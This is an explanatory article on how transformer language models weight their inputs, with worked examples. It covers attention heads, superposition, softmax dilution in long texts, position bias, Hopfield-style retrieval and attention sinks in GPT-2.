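# How neural networks weight their inputs and select among competing internal representations

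## What is selected inside a neural network, and what does the selecting

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The input numbers may represent the pixels of an image or the words of a text, and the output numbers may represent the objects in the image or the next word. The multipliers are called the network's weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. After that, the weights usually stay fixed.

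A network with fixed weights still relies on different parts of different inputs. A language model, which predicts text one piece at a time, may base its next word largely on a name from a page earlier and hardly at all on the hundreds of words in between. It may also give some support to several continuations but output only one. Selection here means whatever gives some inputs, processing units or candidate answers more influence on the output than others. Much of what researchers know about selection concerns the transformer, a design that Millière's encyclopedia entry *Transformers* (2025) describes as the foundation of modern large language models.

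### One sentence through a transformer

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model produced that word. The main steps are common to transformer language models.

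The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector (a list of numbers) for each. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original transformer, built for translation, which used vectors of 512 numbers and added a pattern of numbers to mark each token's place in the sequence. Large models use longer vectors, with up to tens of thousands of numbers according to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

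From here on, the running vector at each position is the residual stream. A layer does not replace it. The layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result, so that at any depth the stream equals the original token vector plus everything the layers have contributed so far. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization, the stream at the end is

x_final = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

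where x₀ is the token's starting vector, a₁ the output of the first attention layer, m₁ the output of the first MLP layer, and so on up the stack. The stream does no processing itself. To "read" from it means to multiply it by a matrix of learned weights, and to "write" to it means to add a vector.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. A head scores how well the current position matches each token up to and including itself, turns the scores into shares that sum to one, and brings in information from each token according to its share. The Aunt Sally text requires two of these transfers. At "Sally", some heads bring in the information that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads give a large share to the position of "Sally", which now holds that information, and copy the name to the current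 position.

An MLP layer applies the same weights to each position separately. In the design of Vaswani and colleagues, the layer expands the 512 numbers at each position to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. Each of the 2,048 intermediate units is a neuron, which computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and affects the output only when that sum is positive.

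After the last layer, the model predicts the next token using only the stream at the final position, the second "Aunt". One more matrix turns that vector into a logit, or score, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The program then applies a simple rule, either taking the most probable token or drawing one at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

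Because the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too (again apart from normalization). If u is the row of the last matrix that belongs to "Sally", then

logit("Sally") = u·x₀ + u·a₁ + u·m₁ + u·a₂ + u·m₂ + …

and every term is the direct contribution of one component to that one candidate. The term u·x₀ runs from the token's starting vector to the output without passing through any layer. It can express only which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". In the example, this direct path can favour whatever names commonly come after "Aunt" in the training text. The particular name from the previous sentence has to arrive through attention, and its score has to beat theirs.

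### Features, and why they crowd each other

The stream at the second "Aunt" has to hold several things at once, among them the word itself and the name that heads have copied there. Researchers call such an item a feature and usually picture it as a direction in the space of possible vectors. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, write a vector that holds several features as

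h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

where w₁ is the direction of the first feature and f₁ its strength on the current input. The format suits the machinery, since a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature with a single weighted sum.

There is less agreement about what should count as a feature. The toy-model paper considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property that a person can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably give a neuron of its own. It favours the last but concedes that it is slightly circular. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some recognisable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. The coordinates of the stream are arbitrary in theory, because rotating the whole stream and the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Privileged Bases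 in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined evidence that individual coordinates do matter in practice, and tentatively attributed this to the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights during training.

A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, according to the 2021 framework paper, there are therefore about 100 neurons in earlier layers for every dimension of the stream, and as many in later layers. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can use these to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

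In the toy-model experiments, researchers trained small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

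Suppose a network uses superposition to represent five features in two dimensions, as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If one feature is present at strength 1 and the others are absent, the readout along each neighbouring direction is therefore 0.31. The readout along the two far directions is −0.81. A unit that zeroes negative values removes the −0.81, and a small threshold removes the 0.31. But if two features that are not neighbours are both present at strength 1, the readout for each drops to 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62, the highest of the five. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together.

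The readout matters as much as the geometry. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) gives the smallest case, two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout that zeroes negative values recovers both almost perfectly, while any purely linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

In 2022 the toy-model team called it very unclear which of these results would carry over to large trained models. The features of a real network are usually unknown, so researchers estimate them, often with sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to split activations into a few active features at a time. Shi and colleagues caution that a feature that fits a description in words may not be one the network uses. They also cite a result in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting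 values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things prompted the idea of superposition, but they can also arise from perpendicular features that are rotated away from the neuron axes. Some crowding is hard to avoid, given the ratio of neurons to dimensions, but researchers have to measure a particular model to learn which candidates overlap and by how much.

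### Inputs, processing units and candidates

Attention heads select among inputs. A head's attention weights at a given position sum to one, so more weight on "Sally" leaves less for "visiting" and "sad". The vectors for tokens that get less weight remain in the residual stream at their own positions, and another head in the same layer may be drawing on them.

Selection among processing units determines which parts of the network act on a token. Some transformers contain a router, a small learned function that picks a few "expert" subnetworks for each token and leaves the rest idle. Ordinary MLP layers like those described above select in a milder way. Every neuron computes its sum, but those with a negative sum contribute nothing, so the subset of neurons that shapes the stream varies from token to token.

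Selection among candidate representations, answers or actions is harder to locate, because the standard transformer has no component dedicated to it. The candidates may be two readings of an ambiguous word, "Sally" and a more common name for an aunt, or the possible moves in a game the network is playing. In a transformer, they can share one vector and become stronger or weaker as the layers add to it. Some of this happens by suppression. *Talking Heads* (2024) analyses a mechanism in two language models that selectively inhibits items in a context, and finds that the models write the relevant features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read. At the output, the softmax makes all the candidate next tokens compete directly, because their probabilities must sum to one.

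In practice these processes overlap. In the Aunt Sally example, much of the choice between names is already made once the heads at the second "Aunt" give most of their weight to the right earlier token.

### What "no central controller" means

A standard transformer has no central controller, meaning a component that inspects all the candidates and chooses among them. Each head and each neuron applies its own learned weights to the vector it reads and adds its result to the stream, and the heads within a layer have no access to one another's results. Vaswani and colleagues describe joining the outputs of all the heads in a layer end to end and multiplying them by a single matrix. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) shows that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding up the products, so this step does not compare one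 head with another.

Between layers, the parts do affect each other. A later head reads a stream that already contains the output of earlier ones, and it can build on that output or cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints in 2021 that some heads and neurons delete what others have written by adding its negative. Kamath and colleagues found a related effect in the Aunt Sally text, where they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to change the model's answer. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. They hypothesize that when one head stops attending to the name, another in a later layer starts to. If that is right, removing a head can change very little even when that head contributes to the intact model's output.

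Even without a controller, training could produce an attention head that settles a certain kind of conflict almost alone. Such a head would still add one term to the sum, computed from its inputs with fixed weights. Only experiments on a given model can establish whether it contains such a head.

Much is still centralised. All the components at a position share one residual stream, so a strong signal there is available to every later layer. All the candidates for the next token end up in one probability distribution, which a softmax computes using only their finished scores and no learned weights. Perhaps most important, one training objective shaped all the weights together. For a language model in the main phase of training, that objective is to raise the probability it assigns to the actual next token. Two heads that never exchange a signal during a run can still complement each other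 closely, because training adjusted both in response to the same prediction errors.

### From Pandemonium to the transformer

The idea that a choice can come out of many simple comparisons is older than the transformer. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed a pattern-recognising machine built from four levels of components he called demons. Data demons store the input and pass it on. Computational demons perform calculations on it. Cognitive demons weigh the results, and each computes a "shriek". At the top, a decision demon "merely selects the loudest". It has no access to the input and receives only the cognitive demons' output, as Oxford University Press' *Sensation & Perception, 4e* explains. Selfridge gave two reasons for such parallel processing: it is often the easier and more natural way to handle data, and nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine whose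 parts all interact at once. His decision demon is closer to the last step of a language model, where a fixed rule picks a token from finished scores, than to a controller that understands the options. But a transformer's components pass partial results through many layers before any final comparison.

Attention entered machine learning through translation. The neural translators of the early 2010s read a sentence word by word and compressed it into one vector of fixed length, from which a second network produced the translation. Translation quality fell as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word. For each word of the translation, their network scored all the source positions, turned the scores into weights that sum to one, and used the weighted sum. They trained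 the scoring function jointly with the rest of the network. On English-to-French translation, for models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the change raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75. Soft weights also let the network draw on several source words at once, which one-to-one matching does not allow. To translate "the" in "the man" as "l'", for example, it needs the next word too. The paper called this a mechanism of attention. In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues removed the word-by-word reading. In their transformer, the tokens of a text attend to one another directly. Each attention layer has eight heads, because a single head would average together information that needs to stay separate. Millière considers the label "attention" potentially misleading, since cognitive science did not directly inspire the transformer.

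## How an attention head weights the tokens before it

At each position, an attention head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices of learned weights and gets three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. If xᵢ is the stream at position i, then

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ

In the 2017 transformer of Vaswani and colleagues, each query, key and value held 64 numbers. The matrices that produce them are the same at every position and for every text, so the attention weights differ from text to text only because the token vectors differ.

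The attention score of token j at position i is the dot product of the query at i and the key at j (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products), divided by the square root of d, the length of a key:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

The division keeps the scores moderate. Suppose the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with mean zero and variance one. If each vector has 64 numbers, the dot product has a typical size of 8, and softmax gives a token that scores 8 higher than another about 3,000 times the weight. Without the division, an untrained head would often put nearly all its weight on a token it had matched by chance. Small changes to its scores would then barely alter the output, so training would have only small gradients to learn from. Dividing by √64 brings the typical size down to 1.

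Next, the causal mask sets the score of every token after position i to minus infinity. During training, a language model predicts the next token at all positions of a text at once, and without the mask it could copy each answer from the position to the right. Softmax turns the remaining scores into shares:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ))

The head averages the values according to these shares. A fourth matrix, W_O, expands the average to the full width of the stream, and the head adds the result:

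xᵢ ← xᵢ + W_O (αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢᵢvᵢ)

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Substituting the definitions of q, k and v into these formulas gives

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ / √d

output at i = αᵢ₁ (W_O W_V) x₁ + … + αᵢᵢ (W_O W_V) xᵢ

The query and key matrices affect a head's output only through their product, and so do the value and output matrices. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues used this to split a head into two parts. The QK circuit, built on W_Qᵀ W_K, determines how much attention goes to each token. The OV circuit, built on W_O W_V, determines what a token contributes when it is attended to. Two positions that give the same token the same weight therefore receive the same contribution from it.

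An attention head's QK circuit determines which tokens it attends to, and its OV circuit determines how those tokens change the output. Because the two are separate, a head can raise the logits of wrong continuations. Elhage and colleagues studied this in models with a single attention layer and no MLP layers, where each circuit can be multiplied out into a table of tokens. The QK table lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier one, and the OV table lists how an attended token changes the logit of every possible next token. Suppose one head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". From "in" and from "at", it attends back to "keep", and its OV circuit raises the logits of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit does not take the current word as input, so the head also raises the logits for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often saw errors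 of this kind. Most of what the heads did was simpler. By a measure the researchers call imperfect, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mainly copied, raising the logit of whatever token they attended to.

The split also lets a researcher run a model once, record all the attention weights, and then hold them fixed in a second run while changing something else. With the weights fixed, the logits of an attention-only model are a linear function of the input tokens, so each contribution is easy to trace. Kamath and colleagues used the same idea in 2025 when they froze attention patterns on the Aunt Sally text.

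### How an earlier head changes a later one

From the second layer on, the stream at a position contains more than the token. Write it as tⱼ + eⱼ, where tⱼ is the token's starting vector and eⱼ is what earlier heads have added. With W standing for W_Qᵀ W_K / √d, and leaving out MLP layers, the score of a later head expands into four terms:

sᵢⱼ = tᵢᵀWtⱼ + eᵢᵀWtⱼ + tᵢᵀWeⱼ + eᵢᵀWeⱼ

The term tᵢᵀWtⱼ compares the two tokens themselves, which is all a head in the first layer can do. Elhage and colleagues call it Q-composition when an earlier head has changed the query, as in eᵢᵀWtⱼ, and K-composition when an earlier head has changed the key, as in tᵢᵀWeⱼ. The last term, eᵢᵀWeⱼ, involves both.

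In the Aunt Sally text, an early head adds information about the preceding word at "Sally". This changes a later head's key at "Sally" so that it matches the query at the second "Aunt". This process is called K-composition, and induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, work this way.

An earlier head can also change a later head's values. This V-composition alters what the later head passes on but not its attention weights. If an early head gives token u a weight of 0.5 at position j, and a later head gives position j a weight of 0.8 at position i, information from u reaches i with a weight of 0.4 after passing through both OV circuits. The two heads behave like one additional head that attends from i to u. Elhage and colleagues found that these "virtual" heads contributed little in their two-layer models, and that the composition that mattered there changed queries and keys.

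Attention heads don't have to interact. Each head typically works with between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the residual stream has, so two heads can read from and write to separate parts of it.

### Competition for a fixed total

Suppose a head at the second "Aunt" has only three earlier tokens to weight, and scores "Sally" at 4, "visiting" at 2 and "sad" at 0. (The numbers are invented.) The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 63, gives shares of about 87%, 12% and 2%.

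If the score of "visiting" rises to 3, the shares become 72%, 27% and 1%. "Sally" loses 15 percentage points even though its query and key match as well as before. In general, a small rise in the score of token j lowers the share of every other token k at a rate of αⱼ × αₖ, so the tokens with the largest shares lose the most. The ratio between "Sally" and "sad" stays at 54.6 to 1, because the ratio of two shares depends only on the difference between their scores.

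It follows that adding the same amount to every score changes nothing. A head cannot respond to an irrelevant text by scoring everything low, since the shares will still sum to one. (The surplus often goes to an attention sink, usually the first token.)

Many low-scoring tokens can together reduce another token's weight more than one high-scoring token does. If 1,000 more tokens that score 0 are added to the earlier example, with its scores of 4, 2 and 0, the sum of the exponentials rises from 63 to 1,063, and the share of "Sally" falls from 87% to about 5%. Each token scoring 0 has less than 0.1%, but together they have 94%. How much this harms the output depends on their values. If these are equally long and point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their combined contribution is only about 3% as long as a single value, so "Sally" may still stand out. If they point the same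 way, their combined contribution is far larger than that of "Sally".

How far ahead must a token be to keep its share? Let one token lead each of m equally scored competitors by a gap g. Its share is

p = exp(g) / (exp(g) + m)

and solving for the gap gives

g = ln m + ln(p / (1 − p))

The first term grows with the logarithm of the number of competitors, and the second depends only on the share required. To hold 90% of the attention, a token needs a lead of 4.5 over 10 competitors, 9.1 over 1,000 and 16.0 over a million. Each tenfold increase in the number of competitors adds 2.3 to the required lead.

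A head can in principle put almost all its attention on one token. The lecture slides *Limitations and Comparisons of Attention Mechanisms* (Ye, 2026) describe a construction in which each token carries a binary address and some content. The key holds the address and its complement, and the query holds the address to look up. Their dot product counts matching bits, so the right token scores at least one bit more than any other. The construction then multiplies the scores by a factor that makes this lead grow faster than ln n, where n is the number of tokens, so almost all the attention lands on the right token. But the factor depends on n, and a trained model has to use the same weights on every text, so it can't choose new weights for each length as someone building a head by hand can.

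### Why attention spreads out in long texts

For fixed weights, there is a proof that focus eventually fails. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, start from a head whose scores all lie within a fixed range of width δ. The most favourable case for any one token is to have the top score while all the others have the bottom one. Even then, with n tokens, its share is at most

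exp(δ) / n

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. They then prove that the scores in a standard transformer do lie within a fixed range. The argument is that a finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of input vectors, that continuous layers turn bounded sets into bounded sets, and that an attention output is a weighted average and so cannot leave the range of the values it averages.

The theorem covers heads that attend to the whole input through softmax with a temperature above zero (the temperature is a number that divides all the scores before softmax). It does not apply to a head that sees only a fixed number of recent tokens. It also does not give the length at which a particular model will fail, because that length depends on δ, and the bound rises exponentially with δ.

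The researchers measured δ, the spread between the highest and lowest score, in two of Google's Gemma models from 2024, using a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across the heads of the smaller model, Gemma 2B, the spread ranged from 2.3 to 14.8, with an average of 5.7. By the formula, a spread of 5.7 caps any single token's share at about 7% in a text of this length. With a spread of 14.8, one token could still hold half the attention in a text of more than two million tokens. In Gemma 7B, the spreads ranged from 0.1 to 32.7. Long inputs can therefore dilute attention far more in some heads than in others in the same model.

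Veličković and colleagues trained a network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16, then tested it on larger sets. Average accuracy over ten training runs fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. The attention weights were sharply concentrated on the right item in small sets but became more even as the sets grew.

One remedy is to multiply all the scores by ln n. A token with a lead of g over the rest then has a share of

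1 / (1 + (n − 1) × n⁻ᵍ)

If the top-scoring token's lead, g, is 1.5 before scaling, the token gets 97% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 99.9% among a million, so the head becomes more focused as the text grows. If g is 0.5, its share is 3% and then 0.1%. The scaling therefore keeps the head focused on long texts only when g is greater than 1. Veličković and colleagues object that the scaling depends only on the number of items and not on how concentrated the weights already are. They propose lowering the temperature when the weights are spread out, which widens every gap between scores, and leaving it unchanged otherwise. Setting the temperature to zero would give all the weight to the top-scoring token, but in large sets that token is often the wrong one.

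Adding the adaptive temperature to the trained network, without changing its weights, raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items, the largest gain at any size, and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384 items. These gains are small compared with the collapse of more than 80 points. Gemma 2B improved more clearly. When researchers fine-tuned it on 30 algorithmic tasks such as sorting, using the adaptive temperature from the start, it did better on nearly all of them. Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc because the theorem still applies to it.

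Other remedies change the attention function. The Differential Transformer subtracts one set of softmax weights from another to try to cancel noise, but according to *SEMA* (2025) its weights also spread out over long texts, as do those of other normalised replacements for softmax. The theorem does not apply to linear attention without normalisation, which replaces the list of earlier keys and values with a running summary of fixed size. Softmax attention keeps every earlier token available, but a fixed-size summary limits how many entries can be looked up. Ye shows that, to look up one of n stored entries, the summary must grow at least in proportion to n log n, while a single layer of ordinary attention can do it with a number of dimensions and bits that grows only as a power of log n.

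### Why some positions have more influence whatever they contain

In all the examples so far, a token received attention because it matched a query. Its position also matters, even when heads score every token equally. With three tokens, A, B and C, the last position then holds a third of each after one attention layer. B's position holds an even mixture of A and B, and A's holds only A, because the causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. When the last position averages all three positions in a second layer, its contents become 61% A, 28% B and 11% C. After a third layer, they are 79%, 18% and 4%.

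The causal mask favours early tokens more strongly with every layer. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) gives the intuition that an earlier token is attended to by more of the tokens after it, and so has more chances to influence them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a network made only of causal attention layers, with bounded weights, the first token's share of what reaches any position approaches 100% as layers are added. The proof relies on softmax always giving each permitted token a share above zero, so information from the first token can always reach later positions. Letting each token attend only to a short window of recent tokens slows this process but doesn't stop it.

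Wu and colleagues noted that real models do not collapse onto their first token. Their proof leaves out the residual stream, which carries each token's vector forward past the attention layers. Suppose that in the three-token example each position keeps half its previous contents and takes the other half from attention. After two layers, the last position holds 32% A, 24% B and 44% C. The middle token has the smallest share because the mask increases the first token's share and the residual stream increases the last token's.

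Two studies from 2026 measured this U shape in language models. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) examined ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured a token's influence by how much a slight change in its input vector changes the probability of the predicted next token, and averaged over 1,000 web texts of 256 tokens to even out differences in content. The profiles of influence by position were broad and often U-shaped. To explain them, they estimated how much of the stream at each layer comes from attention and how much was already there, then multiplied the layers together as in the example. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the predicted influence was off by an average of 9% of the length of the text. Leaving out the residual stream raised the error to 62%.

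Five of the ten models use ALiBi, a position encoding that subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the token's distance. This allowed a stricter test, in which Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted the attention scores from the mask and the penalties alone, without anything that depends on content. For Falcon-RW-7B, the prediction was off by 3% of the text length. This is good evidence that position alone accounts for most of the average profile, but it doesn't show how a head treats a particular text, because averaging over 1,000 texts removes the differences between them.

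Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U shape before training. A 24-layer Qwen2-0.5B network with random weights had it on inputs of 2,048 tokens, and so did untrained GPT-2 networks. After training, the Qwen2 model still favored the two ends of the input in an overall U, but it also had sharp spikes of influence. When Chowdhury joined unrelated 300-token excerpts without separators, the spikes fell on the boundaries between them. The model had learned during training to give extra weight to places where the content changes.

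Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which treats a query or key as a series of number pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to its token's position. The dot product of a rotated query and key therefore depends on the distance between their tokens as well as on their content. In the version given in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026), the fastest pair turns by one radian per token. If a query and a key point the same way in that pair before rotation, their contribution to the score is proportional to 0.54 at a distance of one token, −0.99 at three and 0.96 at six. In a head with keys of 64 numbers, the slowest pair's contribution drops by less than 1% over 1,000 tokens. Depending on which pairs a head relies on, the same content can score higher nearby, far away or at some particular distance. *LLM Biases* (2026)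 concludes that RoPE can favour some positions over others, without necessarily favouring either recent or early ones.

Removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 network left the U shape almost unchanged. Chowdhury infers that efforts to reduce position bias by adjusting the encoding mistake the source of the bias, but a result from an untrained network doesn't establish this for trained ones. In an untrained network, queries and keys point in random directions, so rotating them has no systematic effect. Training can align them, and then the rotation matters. Herasimchyk and colleagues treat any encoding that favours recent tokens as a third influence beside the mask and the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues likewise find that the mask and the encoding have opposing effects.

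RoPE is meant to make scores depend only on relative distance, but a token's absolute position in the text can still have an effect. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) identifies two causes. Under the causal mask, later positions divide their attention among more tokens. The first position can also attend only to itself, so its residual stream develops differently. The paper separates the two causes by letting all positions attend in both directions, which gives every softmax the same number of tokens and leaves only the effect of the residual stream.

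The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from a 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues, who found that models such as GPT-3.5 answered questions less accurately when the relevant document was in the middle of a long input. Neither of the 2026 studies tested whether the influence they measured causes such errors. But Chowdhury cites a more direct result from 2024. Hsieh and colleagues estimated the part of the attention weights that came from position alone, subtracted it, and found that models then used the middle of the input significantly better.

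### Attention as retrieval from a memory

The attention formula also describes a kind of memory. A Hopfield network, named after the physicist John Hopfield, stores a set of patterns and recovers one of them from a partial or noisy cue. It assigns an energy to every possible state and changes its state step by step so that the energy falls, until it settles in a low point, ideally at a stored pattern. In *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020), Ramsauer and colleagues defined a version for patterns made of continuous numbers. If the stored patterns are k₁ to k_N and the current state is q, the energy is

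E(q) = −(1/β) ln(exp(β k₁·q) + … + exp(β k_N·q)) + ½ q·q + constant

The logarithm lowers the energy when q matches a stored pattern well, and the term ½ q·q keeps q from growing without limit. The number β sets how sharply the energy distinguishes good matches from weaker ones. The slope of the energy is zero where q equals the average of the stored patterns, weighted by the softmax of β k₁·q to β k_N·q. The update rule replaces q with that average:

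q_new = α₁k₁ + … + α_N k_N, where α = softmax(β k₁·q, …, β k_N·q)

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that this step never raises the energy. When β is 1/√d, the weights α are the same as those of an attention head with q as its query and the stored patterns as its keys.

Whether the network returns one pattern or a blend depends on β and on how distinct the patterns are. Suppose the network stores two perpendicular patterns of length 1 and the first is the cue. When β is 10, the first pattern gets 99.995% of the weight and the state barely changes. When β is 1, the first pattern's weight falls from 73% at the first update to 61% at the second and 56% at the third, and the state drifts toward an even mixture. For these two patterns, the change comes at β = 2, below which the even mixture is the only fixed point.

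For N patterns, let Δ be the difference between a pattern's dot product with itself and its largest dot product with any other. If the cue is the pattern itself, its share after one update is at least

1 / (1 + (N − 1) × exp(−βΔ))

Retrieving a single pattern therefore requires βΔ to be well above ln N, the same logarithmic condition as for a head picking one token out of many. If a few patterns resemble each other but differ from the rest, a cue near them can retrieve the group's average, which Ramsauer and colleagues call a metastable state. If no pattern is distinct enough, the result is close to the average of all stored patterns. In the transformers they examined, heads in the first layers mostly averaged over all tokens, while heads in higher layers averaged over smaller groups.

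A transformer head differs from this Hopfield network in several ways. It performs one update instead of repeating until the state settles, although Ramsauer and colleagues show that one is enough when the patterns are well separated. It computes queries and keys with different matrices. It returns a mixture of values rather than the stored patterns themselves, so it can match a token by one property and pass on another. Its memory contains the tokens of the current text, which the model stores as it reads but does not retain in its weights.

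## What a head does when nothing in the text is relevant

An attention head has to distribute its full weight even when no earlier token is useful. For example, a head that continues repeated sequences has nothing to copy in a text without repetition. If it spread its weight evenly, it would add an average of unrelated values to the residual stream. Trained language models mostly avoid this by putting the spare weight on the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing.

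A token that absorbs attention in this way is called an attention sink, a name Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2023. As Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026) recount in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Xiao's group had tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens available to a model. This worked until the first few tokens dropped out and the model's predictions collapsed. Keeping four initial tokens restored the predictions.

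The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. Nothing later in the text affects its key or value, and in many models it is a fixed marker that opens every text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (Fu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in several models the first token's value vector is far shorter than the others. Setting that vector to zero barely reduced performance.

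The first token can receive a large share of a model's attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 15 billion parameters gave the first token 46.7% of its attention on average, and 83% in one layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of about 80% for Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta.

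### The weight on the sink works as a gate

Take one head at one position, and let token 1 be the sink. If v₁ is zero, the first term of the weighted average disappears, and the rest can be rewritten as

α₂v₂ + … + αᵢvᵢ = (1 − α₁) × (β₂v₂ + … + βᵢvᵢ), where βⱼ = αⱼ / (1 − α₁)

The shares β₂ to βᵢ sum to one. They are exactly the weights that softmax would have given these tokens if the sink had been absent. The sink therefore leaves the proportions among the other tokens alone and multiplies the whole output by 1 − α₁, which Fu and colleagues call an implicit gate. In terms of the attention scores, the gate is

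1 − α₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₁ − S)), where S = ln(exp(s₂) + … + exp(sᵢ))

This is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, applied to S − s₁. The sink's score, s₁, acts as a threshold. The gate opens when some token matches the query well enough to raise S above s₁, and stays nearly closed when no token matches well.

In the earlier example, "Sally", "visiting" and "sad" scored 4, 2 and 0, which makes S about 4.1. With a sink that scores 0, the gate is 98% open. With a sink at 8, it is 2% open, and the head contributes almost nothing, even though "Sally" still gets 87% of the attention that doesn't go to the sink. The threshold also depends on the length of the text. Adding 1,000 tokens that score 0 raises S to about 7.0, and the same sink at 8 now leaves the gate 26% open. Unless the sink's score also rises, a head that adds almost nothing to the output on a short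 text can add much more on a long one, even when the extra tokens are irrelevant.

Some heads switch between attending to relevant tokens and attending to the first token. Barbero's group describes one in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token, whose value vector is small. Guo and colleagues reported in 2024 that a head in Llama 2-7B attended to varied tokens in computer code but concentrated on the first token in Wikipedia text.

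### How GPT-2 builds its sink

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink to particular weights in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a fixed learned vector, the query bias b_Q, to every query. When the attention score is multiplied out, one of its terms is

b_Q · (W_K xⱼ)

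which depends on the attended token j but not on the position that attends to it. If this term is large for the first token, every later position gets a strong push towards that token, whatever it is looking for.

The first token's attention score is large because of how GPT-2 marks position. The model adds a learned position vector to each token's vector. The MLP in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into a signal with enormous values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates. The query bias and the key matrix together respond most strongly to those same coordinates in almost every layer.

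To test this account, Ran-Milo and colleagues altered the model while it processed 300 texts of ordinary language, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the share of attention that tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first token. In the unaltered model, this share was 56.3%. Removing the query bias lowered it to 25.1%, and skipping all the MLPs lowered it to 28.3%. Swapping the MLP's version of the position signal between the first two positions lowered it to 3.5%, but swapping the raw position vectors at the same point in the network barely changed it (55.7%). The later layers therefore rely on the processed signal. Erasing the identity of the first token also made almost no difference (56.1%).

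Without the query bias, the first token still receives several times an even share of the attention, so even in GPT-2 the bias is only part of the mechanism. Other models form sinks without a query bias or without learned position vectors. The researchers conclude that sinks must form in different ways in different architectures, and that a method for removing the sink from one trained model may fail on another.

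### Why training produces sinks

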